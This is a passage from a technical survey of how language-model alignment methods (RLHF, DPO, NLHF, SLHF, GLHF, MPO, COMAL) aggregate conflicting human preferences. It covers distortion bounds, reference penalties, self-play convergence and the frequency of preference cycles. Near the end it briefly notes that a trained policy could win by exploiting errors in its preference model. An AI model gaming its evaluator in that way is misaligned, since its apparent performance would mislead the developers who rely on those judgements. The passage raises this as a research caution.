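which is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large. NLHF's distortion is exactly D(β), which Gölz and colleagues also write as (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as β grows. If each judge answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee a lower distortion once there are enough responses. Without a reference penalty, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least (1 − o(1))β, about twice as high as NLHF's for large β, and at most D(β)². Their formulas give these values:

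| Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | β | NLHF | RLHF and DPO, at least | RLHF and DPO, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 | 11.97 |

In the 1% case, NLHF always achieves at least 43% of the best average utility, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

The proof that no rule can do better uses a population in which every comparison is a coin flip. At β = 4.6, for example, 2.3% of the judges value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.7% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel, so every pair splits evenly. But a has an average utility of 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of each other response. The comparisons give no information about which response is a, so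 when there are many responses, any rule will usually fail to choose it.

A tiny change in utilities makes response a narrowly lose every comparison. It is then the Condorcet loser, although its average utility is still more than twice that of any other response. Gölz and colleagues use this to extend the bound to judges who each answer several comparisons. The extended bound covers every rule that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. Both RLHF and NLHF meet this condition. When the target is average utility, avoiding the Condorcet loser can therefore rule out the best response, even though avoiding it looked like a minimal requirement when the target was the majority's choice.

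The ratio makes this population look worse than it is. The best response beats the others by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding a constant to everyone's utilities would change the ratio without changing any comparison. We can instead choose the groups to maximise the difference. If 40.5% of the judges value a at 1 and the other 59.5% value the remaining responses at 0.35, the comparisons still split evenly, and the averages are 0.40 and 0.21. The ratio is smaller, but I would worry more about this population because the average loss is about a fifth of the scale.

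### Why NLHF loses less than RLHF

The proofs replace the logistic curve with straight lines. For gaps between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero and above the chord that joins its endpoints. With U for average utility, this gives

p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ β · [L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)],

where L = ¼ is the slope of the tangent and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is the slope of the chord. The ratio L/ℓ is D(β).

The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Putting these two policies into the inequality makes the left side at least zero, so L·U(NLHF) ≥ ℓ·U(best). The highest average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times that of the NLHF policy.

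RLHF chooses the response with the highest average win rate against the sampled opponents, so the proof cannot compare that response directly with the best one. It compares the chosen response with the average opponent, and then the average opponent with the best response. Each step can lose a factor of D(β), so together they can lose D(β)².

With a reference penalty, the fair benchmark is the best policy that stays equally close to the reference. NLHF's bound doesn't change, because its opponent can still choose that policy. RLHF can do far worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, and we can put numbers to their construction at β = 10:

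| | Value to 0.02% of judges | Value to the other 99.98% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.9998 |

Almost everyone prefers c to both of the others, but b beats c slightly more often than a does, 0.0245% of the time against 0.0223%. If c appears in the data 100,000 times as often as a or b, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from their comparisons with c, so RLHF gives b the higher reward, although 73% of judges prefer a to b. This matters only if the policy cannot answer c, as when the reference policy splits its probability between a and b and practically never gives c. The penalty then prevents the trained policy from choosing c, and RLHF moves to b. As the reference probability of c shrinks to zero, RLHF's average utility falls to 1/500 of what was possible. NLHF compares a with b directly and moves to a.

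In this construction the loss grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove that no function of β bounds RLHF's distortion if developers select the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing each independently. They note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, uses the same Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

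The exponential example needs a large mismatch between the responses that judges compare and the responses that the reference policy gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies RLHF without this mismatch, using a version that clips extreme rewards before training the policy. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), the distortion of this version grows only in proportion to β if developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the reference policy. This matches NLHF's rate up to a constant factor. The result makes RLHF look much safer for developers who collect fresh comparisons from their own model, but it doesn't apply to those who train on someone else's dataset.

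### Guarantees for groups

A policy can have a good average and still serve some of the judges badly. If half of them value only A and the other half value only B, any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of one half. A service that can identify each user's group could satisfy everyone. Brodkey and colleagues (October 2026) study this case on the grounds that chatbots with user accounts already have access to settings, custom instructions and saved memories.

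If the groups don't overlap, developers can run NLHF separately on each. But one person may be over 60, a parent and an expert, and K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, keeps one policy per group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it moves those policies towards responses that seem to beat the current mixture, and adjusts each policy's weight according to how well that policy did against the mixture. The final policy is the average of all the mixtures from training.

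For every named group, GLHF provably does at most slightly worse than the best fixed policy for that group. The gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, and grows only slowly with the number of groups. By the straight-line argument, the distortion bound D(β) then holds for all groups simultaneously, with each group measured against its own best fixed policy.

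The bound can't improve if group membership is unrelated to preferences, but it is tighter when members of a group have similar preferences. Let R be the average utility members would get from their individual favourites minus the average they would get from the group's best fixed policy. With enough data, GLHF's loss is at most (D(β) − 1)·R. If all members share a favourite response and the reference penalty permits it, R and the loss are both zero.

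Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the ratings to measure utility. Across six overlapping groups, including ones based on age, expertise and having children, the distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08 for GLHF, 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for an untrained policy that served each coffee equally often. NLHF, which trains for the whole population, therefore did worse on this measure than no training. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for the untrained policy.

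These are small tests, with at most six responses, and the researchers picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. Still, the comparisons followed the ratings without noise, a case in which D(β) is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. GLHF's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the worst-case analysis.

### Matching the judges' preferences

Other researchers want the policy's probabilities to reflect how opinion divides, rather than a single best response. Xiao and others proposed one version, *preference matching*, in 2024, before their work on RLHF with single labels. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with rewards r(y), the target policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If there are two responses and 60% of people prefer the first, the policy gives the first 60% of the time. Ordinary RLHF makes the probabilities proportional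 to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), which matches this target when the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1, but not in general.

NLHF reaches the majority's choice through a game, but Shi and colleagues prove that this approach cannot reach the present target in general. Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds, no smooth payoff Ψ(p) that developers could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to the target policy.

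A short argument shows the difficulty when the same payoff has to work for lists of two and three responses. Write wᵢ = e^r(yᵢ), so the target gives response i a probability proportional to wᵢ. If the equilibrium is unique and uses every response, the opponent must be indifferent between all of its replies. Define

f(i, j) = wᵢ · [Ψ(½) − Ψ(p(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ))].

For two responses, indifference requires f(1, 2) = f(2, 1). For three, it also requires

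f(1, 2) + f(1, 3) = f(1, 2) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 3),

so all three values of f are equal. Now let w₂ approach w₁. The first two responses become nearly tied, and f(1, 2) shrinks to zero because Ψ is continuous. But f(1, 3) doesn't depend on response 2, so it must have been zero all along. The same reasoning applies to every possible pair, which makes the payoff constant. Every policy is then an equilibrium, and the equilibrium is not unique.

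### Shares in proportion to first choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group judges by their favourite response and aim to give each response a probability equal to its group's share of the judges. Picking a judge at random and returning that judge's favourite would achieve this exactly. The target doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

Pairwise preferences don't contain enough information to give each response a share proportional to the number of judges who rank it first. Suppose half the judges rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but now A is nobody's favourite. No method that uses only the win rates can give the right shares in both cases.

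The win rates still limit the share of judges who can rank a response first. Those judges prefer it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate, u(y). Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to u(y), whereas the Leader in SLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest u(y).

In Population 1, the lowest win rates are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and in Population 2 they are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Both sets sum to 1, so the method recovers the exact shares of first choices. It does less well when a compromise is popular. In the earlier example where C beats both A and B by 60 to 40 but only 20% of judges rank it first, the lowest win rates are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The policy outputs C 43% of the time, more than double its share of first choices, and outputs A and B 29% of the time each, instead of 40%.

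Kim and colleagues state their goals as four axioms, and their method satisfies all of them:

- *Monotonicity*: moving a response up in some judges' rankings never lowers its probability.
- *Pareto efficiency*: the policy favours a response over another that every judge ranks below it. Here the worse response has a u of zero, so the policy never gives it.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each response gets at least a fraction α of its group's share, where α may depend on the population but is always positive.
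- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group that lies about its rankings can gain only so much. If its true share is w, its favourite's probability can't exceed (1 + w)/2, so a group of 20% can never push its favourite above 60%.

RLHF and NLHF fail the last two axioms. When 50.1% prefer one of two responses, both methods always give that response, and a few dishonest votes could reverse the outcome. Like exact proportional shares, the third axiom rules out Condorcet consistency.

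For this method, α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the u values, which developers can compute from the data. No method based on win rates can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. This limit is serious for language models because M is huge. Near-duplicates, for example, can lower the probability of other responses. If 60% of judges prefer A to B, the method gives B 40% of the time. If the list contains ten wordings of A that judges can't tell apart, each wording has a u of 0.5, the u values sum to 5.4, and B's probability falls to 7%. To prevent this, developers would have to group responses by meaning first.

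In their experiments, Kim and colleagues added a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares to the Leader's choice. They first tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional version won 60% of comparisons with a policy that picked films at random, and every film got at least 49% of its share. RLHF and NLHF won 78% and 77%, but left some groups with nothing.

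They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. On made-up questions about favourite colours, the worst-served colour got 9% of its share, compared with almost zero under DPO. However, the win rate against the untrained model fell from 86% to 62%. The differences were smaller on ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups of users. The worst-served group got 50% of its share instead of 38% when the groups preferred different writing styles, and 14% instead of 13% when they differed in expertise. GPT-4.1 also decided which group each response suited, so some of these differences may be noise.

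Even perfectly proportional answers would serve individual users poorly. In Population 1, a policy that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives a random user their favourite with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, compared with 60% if it always answers A. Proportional shares make sense if the aim is to keep minority views visible across many conversations. When a user asks only once and the service knows their group, a policy that depends on the group seems better.

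### What richer questions can reveal

The limits on average utility come from the questions as much as from the methods. Developers could ask each judge the same question several times, ask for the best of three responses, or record how long each answer takes. The two-group example from the start of the section shows what the first two would add, assuming that repeated answers are independent:

| Question | Outcome favours y | Outcome favours y′ |
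|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| The same comparison twice, both answers agreeing | 35.1% | 35.7% |
| The same comparison three times, all answers agreeing | 30.1% | 26.1% |
| Best of three, against two equally good versions of the rival | 40.7% | 39.2% |

Asking each judge twice doesn't change whether y or y′ wins. If a judge picks y with probability s, the probability of two answers for y minus the probability of two for y′ is s² − (1 − s)² = 2s − 1, the same difference as for one answer. But the second answer shows how much the judges differ. Here the two answers agree 71% of the time, whereas they would agree only about half the time if everyone were nearly indifferent. Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO uses this kind of information. In Gölz and colleagues' coin-flip population, a rule could use it to detect that a is unusual. Asking three times gives more weight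 to judges with strong preferences, and y correctly comes out ahead.

The best-of-three question works because adding a second rival keeps the outcome uncertain for larger utility gaps. A judge with a gap of 3 picks y 95% of the time against one rival, so a stronger preference can raise that rate only slightly. Against two rivals, the judge picks y 91% of the time. These figures assume that each judge picks a response with probability proportional to e^utility. Real judges may treat two versions of an answer as one option, so developers would need rivals that are similarly good but clearly different.

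Richer answers don't help if developers break them into separate pairs and run the usual methods. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for NLHF and other rules that avoid Condorcet losers still applies when judges rank several responses at a time.

Response times could provide even more information. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the utility gap d, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold of a or −a. If the noise has unit variance, the judge picks the better response with probability σ(2ad) and takes a·tanh(ad)/d units of time on average. Setting a = ½ gives the same choice probabilities as before. With this threshold, judges with a gap of 3 take 0.15 units on average, and those with a gap of 1 take 0.23.

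Under this model, one timed answer per judge is enough to identify the average gap. Each answer counts as +1 for y or −1 for y′, multiplied by a weight that is about a/t for very fast answers and falls to zero for slow ones. The probability density of an answer at time t depends on d only through exp(±ad − d²t/2), and inverting a Laplace transform gives a weight that makes the expected weighted answer exactly d. Averaging over the judges then gives the average gap, however much they disagree.

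The model assumes that everyone has the same threshold, but cautious people have higher ones. It also describes decisions that take a second or two, whereas a judge comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading.

Developers who use repeated answers, three-way choices or response times are treating consistency or speed as a sign of how much a judge cares. But an accountant will spot a wrong total quickly and every time without having much at stake, and someone choosing between two pieces of medical advice may hesitate over a decision that matters a great deal. These data can recover the average utility that the choice model defines, but developers still have to decide whether that utility measures satisfaction.

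## What the reference penalty and imperfect convergence change

Most of the consistency theorems describe objectives with no reference penalty, solved exactly. Shi and colleagues, for instance, prove that NLHF is Condorcet and Smith consistent at τ = 0. Developers train with a positive τ and stop after a limited number of steps. The penalty can leave the majority's choice less likely than its rival. Imperfect convergence matters most when preferences are cyclic, because the simplest form of self-play then circles the equilibrium without converging to it.

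### The penalised solutions

RLHF's penalised solution is the formula that DPO starts from:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

Dividing by π_ref(y) shows that a response with a higher reward has a larger ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which is the factor by which training changed its probability. Its final probability may still be lower than that of a response with a lower reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that with an unrestricted Bradley-Terry reward, the ratios follow the Borda order. Developers can therefore recover RLHF's ordering at any τ by comparing the trained model with its reference, but users see responses drawn from π, whose probabilities may follow a different order.

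For NLHF, the win rate against the policy itself replaces the reward:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

Here π appears on both sides, and exactly one policy satisfies the equation.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, and the reference policy answers A 10% of the time. Whichever response the opponent gives, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's (0.5 against 0.4 when the opponent answers A, and 0.6 against 0.5 when it answers B). NLHF therefore multiplies A's odds, which start at 1 to 9, by e^(0.1/τ). At τ = 0.1 this factor is 2.7, which raises A's probability to only 23%. A's probability passes one half when 0.1/τ exceeds ln 9, or when τ is below about 0.046.

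RLHF fits a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the same judgements. At τ = 0.1, this gap multiplies A's odds by 58 and raises A's probability to 87%.

| Probability of A | τ = 1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 11% | 15% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| RLHF | 14% | 46% | 87% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

This doesn't make RLHF better at finding the majority's choice. The two methods measure payoffs on different scales, so the same τ constrains them by different amounts. In this example, RLHF with τ = 0.405 gives the same policy as NLHF with τ = 0.1. No fixed conversion works for every pair, because the ratio of RLHF's payoff gap to NLHF's is 4 for a 60% majority, 5.5 for a 90% majority and over 9 for a 99% majority. An experiment that gives both methods the same τ therefore constrains NLHF more. Comparing policies at the same distance from the reference would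 be fairer.

Because a win rate can't exceed 1, NLHF can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), or about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. In the earlier example, the reference made one text e²⁰ times as likely as another. At τ = 0.1, the second text would remain less likely than the first even if every judge preferred it.

### The Leader with a penalised Follower

SLHF's Leader solves an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward is the score derived earlier,

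v(y) = −τ_F ln E[exp(−p(y ≻ y′)/τ_F)],

where τ_F is the strength of the Follower's penalty and y′ is drawn from the Follower's reference policy, ω_ref.

In the two-response example, suppose the Follower's reference policy is the same whichever response it reads. A does 0.1 better than B against either reply, so v(A) − v(B) = 0.1 for every τ_F. The Leader's probabilities therefore match NLHF's whenever τ_L equals NLHF's τ.

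With three responses, the Follower's penalty can change which response scores highest. As τ_F grows, the Follower stays closer to its reference, and v(y) moves from y's worst result towards its average result against ω_ref, a Borda score. In Population 1, with a uniform ω_ref, the Leader's best response changes from A to B once τ_F exceeds about 0.42. Removing the Leader's penalty would not change it back to A, so Condorcet consistency depends on both penalties being weak.

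NLHF shifts in the same direction. In Population 1 with a uniform reference, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.64, 0.31 and 0.05 at τ = 0.1. Above τ ≈ 0.43, B becomes more likely than A, because the policy stays so close to the reference that C remains a common opponent and B's wins over C outweigh its losses to A.

### Properties that survive the penalty

Strict Condorcet and Smith consistency fail at every positive τ, but NLHF keeps weaker versions of several guarantees. Rearranging its penalised solution gives

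ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = (p(y ≻ π) − ½)/τ + KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The last term is never negative, so any response that wins more than half the time against π becomes more likely than it was under the reference. A Condorcet winner always does, so penalised NLHF raises its probability for any reference and τ, although it may raise another response's probability by more. RLHF can lower the Condorcet winner's probability. In Population 1, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, it cuts A's probability from 33% to about 5% and gives B about 95%.

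With the penalty, the equilibrium is still guaranteed to win at least half the time against every policy that is at least as close to the reference as it is, which is why NLHF's distortion bound still holds. A policy further from the reference can beat it more than half the time. In the two-response example with τ = 0.1, always answering A beats the equilibrium 58% of the time.

Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, calls a policy an ε-maximal lottery if it wins at least ½ − ε of the time against every opponent. He studies several models that learn from different judges and compare their responses with one another's. If each model keeps its own fixed reference policy, their policies generally differ, but any weighted average of them at a fixed point is an approximate maximal lottery.

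Two other properties carry over without much change:

- If every judge ranks y above y′, then y does at least as well against every opponent and strictly better against some. Its ratio to the reference is therefore higher. Its final probability may still be lower if the reference strongly favours y′.
- If two groups of judges have the same penalised equilibrium, with the same reference and τ, pooling them leaves it unchanged. The win rates in the pooled group are averages of those in the two groups, so the equation still holds.

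The penalty has some advantages, and can make the equilibrium less sensitive to small changes in preferences. Without a penalty, raising the share of judges in Population 2 who prefer C to A from 49.9% to 50.1% cuts A's probability from 1 to 0.55. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the same change moves every response's probability by less than half a percentage point.

Near-duplicates also do less damage. In the earlier example where 51% of judges preferred C′, a rewording of C, the unpenalised equilibrium gave C′ all of their joint probability. If the reference splits C's probability equally between the two wordings, the penalised equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives C′ only about 2.5% more probability than C.

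*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* claims more broadly that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while the Borda rule still fails key axioms even then. Ma and colleagues cite a related 2026 paper by Ezgi Korkmaz on the axiomatic value of regularisation. The stability gains above fit that claim, but developers lose exact Condorcet consistency in exchange.

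The effect of adding an exact copy of C also depends on the form of the penalty. Ma and colleagues give the sum of squared probabilities as a common alternative to the KL penalty. Under that penalty, duplicating C would tend to raise the total probability of C and its copy, because spreading probability over two entries lowers the sum of squares. The KL penalty avoids this when C and its copy split C's original reference probability.

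### Why self-play can circle the equilibrium

Some experiments use a penalty so weak that the exact solution hardly differs from the unpenalised one. Pásztor and colleagues selected τ = 0.001 by search for all three of their methods. At that value, the exact NLHF equilibrium in the two-response example gives A almost every time. Whether a trained model does so depends on the algorithm.

The simplest algorithm makes a response more likely when it does well against the current policy:

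π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · p(y ≻ π_t)),

where η is the step size. In Population 2, starting from equal probabilities, A wins 55% of its contests, B 52% and C 43%, so A gains at first. As A becomes common, C gains because it beats A. C's rise then helps B, and B's rise helps A again.

A short calculation shows that the policy never settles. Let π* be the equilibrium, which uses all three responses and so wins exactly half the time against every policy. In one step, the distance KL(π* ‖ π_t) changes by

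ln E[exp(η · p(y ≻ π_t))] − η/2,

where y comes from π_t. The average of p(y ≻ π_t) is one half, because a policy ties with itself, and the exponential function is convex, so the first term is at least η/2. The distance therefore never falls, and it grows unless π_t is already an equilibrium. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it.

The problem does not arise when one answer, A, is a Condorcet winner. Always answering A then wins more than half the time against any other policy, and with small enough steps A's probability keeps rising towards 1.

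Even in a cycle, the average of all the policies from training approaches the equilibrium. After T rounds, response y's win rate against this average is at most

½ + ln(1/π₁(y))/(ηT) + η/8.

With three equally likely responses at the start, η = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, no response beats the average policy more than 52.4% of the time. This is an *average-iterate* guarantee. Under a *last-iterate* guarantee, the policy at the end of training converges.

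The difference matters in practice because developers deploy one model. To use the average policy, they would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the networks' weights would generally produce a different policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) objects to the storage and inference compute needed to keep many models.

A reference penalty stops the circling by pulling every step towards a fixed point. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a suitable step size η and penalty strength τ, each step multiplies the distance to the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2. At the largest step size the theorem allows, the distance is guaranteed to halve at least every 70 steps or so when τ = 0.1, but only about every 6,900 steps when τ = 0.01.

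A stronger penalty therefore speeds up convergence but changes the equilibrium reached. In Population 2 with a uniform reference, the penalised equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.51, 0.24 and 0.25, compared with 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 without a penalty. Always answering A beats this penalised equilibrium 54% of the time.

### Moving the reference

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) and COMAL avoid this trade-off by solving a series of penalised games, using each game's solution as the reference for the next. In the two-response example, with τ fixed at 0.1, A's probability rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94% over five rounds.

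In this example, t rounds with penalty τ give the same policy as one game with penalty τ/t. Ten rounds at τ = 0.1 therefore give the same policy as one game at τ = 0.01, but each round converges at the faster rate of the stronger penalty.

The method also works in a cycle. Each round produces the policy that satisfies

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π_(t+1))/τ).

The formula matches the one for plain self-play with step size 1/τ, except that it scores responses against the new policy instead of the old one. Repeating the earlier calculation shows that KL(π* ‖ π_t) falls by exactly KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t) in each round, so the policy keeps getting closer to the equilibrium until it stops moving. Because the new policy appears on both sides of the formula, each round needs its own inner training loop.

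COMAL's main convergence theorem assumes that some equilibrium uses every response the starting policy can produce. That assumption fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, since the only equilibrium then always produces that one response. This seems harmless, because the same calculation shows that the winner's probability rises in every round until it reaches 1.

The two papers disagree about whether MPO's theory covers approximate solutions to each penalised game. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues say that it requires exact solutions, while their own theory allows approximate ones. Wang and colleagues say that an additional theorem extends their analysis of MPO to approximate solutions. In practice, MPO replaces the reference after a preset number of steps, because it is hard to tell when a language model has reached the equilibrium of the current game.

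Wang and colleagues first illustrate the problem with Kuhn poker, a very small card game. They find that standard reinforcement-learning methods have poor last-iterate convergence in this game. They report that MPO converges much faster than ordinary mirror descent, the family of methods that includes plain self-play, and that it substantially improves language models.

In a synthetic game with three responses, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues found that COMAL was the only one of five methods to reach the equilibrium. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B on UltraFeedback prompts. COMAL won at least 60.2% of comparisons against each competing method on the Llama model and at least 56.8% on the Qwen model. It added only a few percent to the amount of computation.

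The language-model results are weaker evidence of convergence than the synthetic game, because an equilibrium policy should win at least half the time against every possible opponent and the experiments cover only a few. A better test would be to train a new policy to beat the finished model. As in the SLHF experiments, a policy could also win by exploiting errors in the preference model that judges it.

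Such exploitation is a greater concern when the reference moves. A fixed reference keeps the policy near text that the original model would plausibly write, where the preference model is more likely to be accurate. With a moving reference, the original model no longer restrains the policy after many rounds. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues acknowledge the risk of drift and report that training stayed stable. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover this risk because it takes the preference function as given.

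### Shared references between models

When several models learn together with a shared moving reference, τ can affect how much each model's rewards count in the outcome. Vojnović considers models that each learn from their own judges and use an average of the other models' policies as the reference. If each model scores responses by a fixed reward, all of them end up with the response that has the highest weighted sum of rewards. A model's weight is its long-run share in the averaging divided by its τ, so halving its τ doubles its weight.

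In one of his examples, a central model has a quarter of the influence and two others share the rest. The central model's reward is 6 units higher for one response, and the other two models' rewards are each 1 unit higher for a different response. The weighted sums are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the central model's choice wins.

The outcome changes if the models score responses by their win rates against one another's current policies. However strong the preference, a win rate can exceed a tie by at most 0.5, so the central model's choice scores at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Judges with a reward gap of 1 prefer the other response 73% of the time, which is 0.23 above a tie, so that response wins with a score of 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17.

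Vojnović also trained three language models on different attributes of a human-rated dataset. They ended up producing the response that the weighted-reward rule predicts, although his theorems assume exact solutions that language models don't reach.

### StackelbergGDA

StackelbergGDA, the algorithm that Pásztor and colleagues use for SLHF, has a convergence guarantee only for its average iterate. The result they cite is for equal step sizes, but in their main experiments the Follower's step size was five times the Leader's. They list last-iterate convergence as an open problem and suggest methods from game theory that might achieve it.

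Circling is less of a threat to SLHF than to NLHF because the Follower's best reply to a given response doesn't depend on how often the Leader gives that response. If each policy could assign any probabilities, developers could train the Follower to completion and then train the Leader against its fixed replies. Each stage would be an ordinary maximisation problem with a last-iterate guarantee. In StackelbergGDA, however, one network plays both roles, so each update to the Leader can also change the Follower's replies.

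## How often real preferences meet the conditions

The counterexamples depend on judges disagreeing in particular patterns, so their importance depends on how common those patterns are. Four conditions are easy to confuse:

- the Bradley-Terry model holds
- the majority comparisons form a full ranking
- there is no cycle anywhere
- a Condorcet winner exists

Without ties, preferences have a full ranking exactly when they have no cycle. Bradley-Terry implies a full ranking, which implies a Condorcet winner, but neither converse holds.

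| Example | Bradley-Terry holds | Full ranking, no cycle | Condorcet winner exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward explains every split | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| W beats X, Y and Z, which form a cycle | No | No | Yes |
| Population 2 | No | No | No |

NLHF and SLHF need only a Condorcet winner to find the majority's choice, whereas RLHF is guaranteed to find it only under Bradley-Terry. Preferences can contain cycles and still have a Condorcet winner, so a study that finds cycles doesn't show that NLHF has to mix responses. RLHF could still miss the majority's choice when a study finds no cycles, because preferences without cycles can violate Bradley-Terry.

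### Random rankings

Liu and colleagues calculate how often cycles arise when a panel of m judges ranks n responses at random. In the simplest case, which voting theorists call *impartial culture*, every ranking is equally likely and the judges choose independently. For any fixed panel of at least three judges, two things happen as the number of responses grows:

- The probability of at least one cycle tends to one. It is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.
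- The probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero, roughly in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up.

With three judges, the chance of a winner scales roughly as the number of responses to the power −½, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance. With a large panel, the exponent is close to −1.

Both results also hold under the *Luce model*, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A judge picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. The results require the weights to stay within fixed limits as the list of responses grows. Even the response with the highest weight then eventually stops winning reliably, because among enough rivals there will be one that most of a small panel happens to prefer.

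These results hold the number of annotators fixed, but a later paper, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describes them as showing that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. Under the Luce model with unequal weights, the chance of a cycle instead falls towards zero as annotators are added. Each response y in that model has a weight w(y), and an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability w(y)/(w(y) + w(y′)). The population therefore follows Bradley-Terry exactly and has no cycles, though a finite panel of annotators can still produce one. If three responses have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three annotators produces a cycle 3.3% of the time and a panel of 101 less than 0.1% of the time.

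Shi and colleagues write that the probability of preferences satisfying Bradley-Terry vanishes under impartial culture, where each person's ranking is drawn uniformly at random. This is true for a fixed panel as the number of responses grows. But the population from which the panel is drawn splits evenly on every pair of responses, and Bradley-Terry fits that perfectly with equal rewards. The theorems therefore describe the preferences of a few people over a very long list of responses. Liu and colleagues conclude from them that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences, but that conclusion would also require cycles in the population's preferences.

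For three responses and a very large number of judges, impartial culture gives a cycle with probability

¼ − (3/2π) · arcsin(⅓) ≈ 8.8%.

Under the same model, there is no Condorcet winner 18% of the time with four responses and 49% of the time with ten. Liu and colleagues' figure for three responses is about 6%, but it comes from a different model, in which every way of dividing the judges among the six rankings is equally likely.

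Impartial culture exaggerates ordinary disagreement because it assumes that no response is better than any other. Real judges agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one, and they share much of their taste. Under impartial culture, a typical majority among 1,001 judges is only about 51%, and chance decides which response wins. If the population's majorities formed a ranking and were all at least 55%, a panel of that size would get each comparison right more than 99.9% of the time. However, the rate of cycles can still exceed 8.8%. Population 2 has a cycle because of how its three groups differ, and adding judges would not remove it.

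### A preference model with five voters

Pásztor and colleagues trained a preference model on HelpSteer2 in which five learned reward functions, one per attribute, vote on each pair of responses. To look for cycles in the model's preferences, they took 20 responses to each validation prompt, five from each of four models, and compared every pair. They found at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts, and almost 19 million cycles in total.

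Cycles are a smaller problem than these two numbers suggest. Twenty responses contain 1,140 triples. If the five reward functions ranked the responses at random, about 6.9% of the triples would be cycles, or 79 per prompt. In the data, 43% of prompts have no cycle and another 33% have between one and nine cycles of any length, so fewer than 1% of triples are cyclic for about three-quarters of prompts. The 2.5% of prompts with at least 1,000 cycles must account for more than 95% of the 19 million cycles. At most 57% of prompts lack a Condorcet winner, and the true share may be lower because many of the cycles may involve only poor responses.

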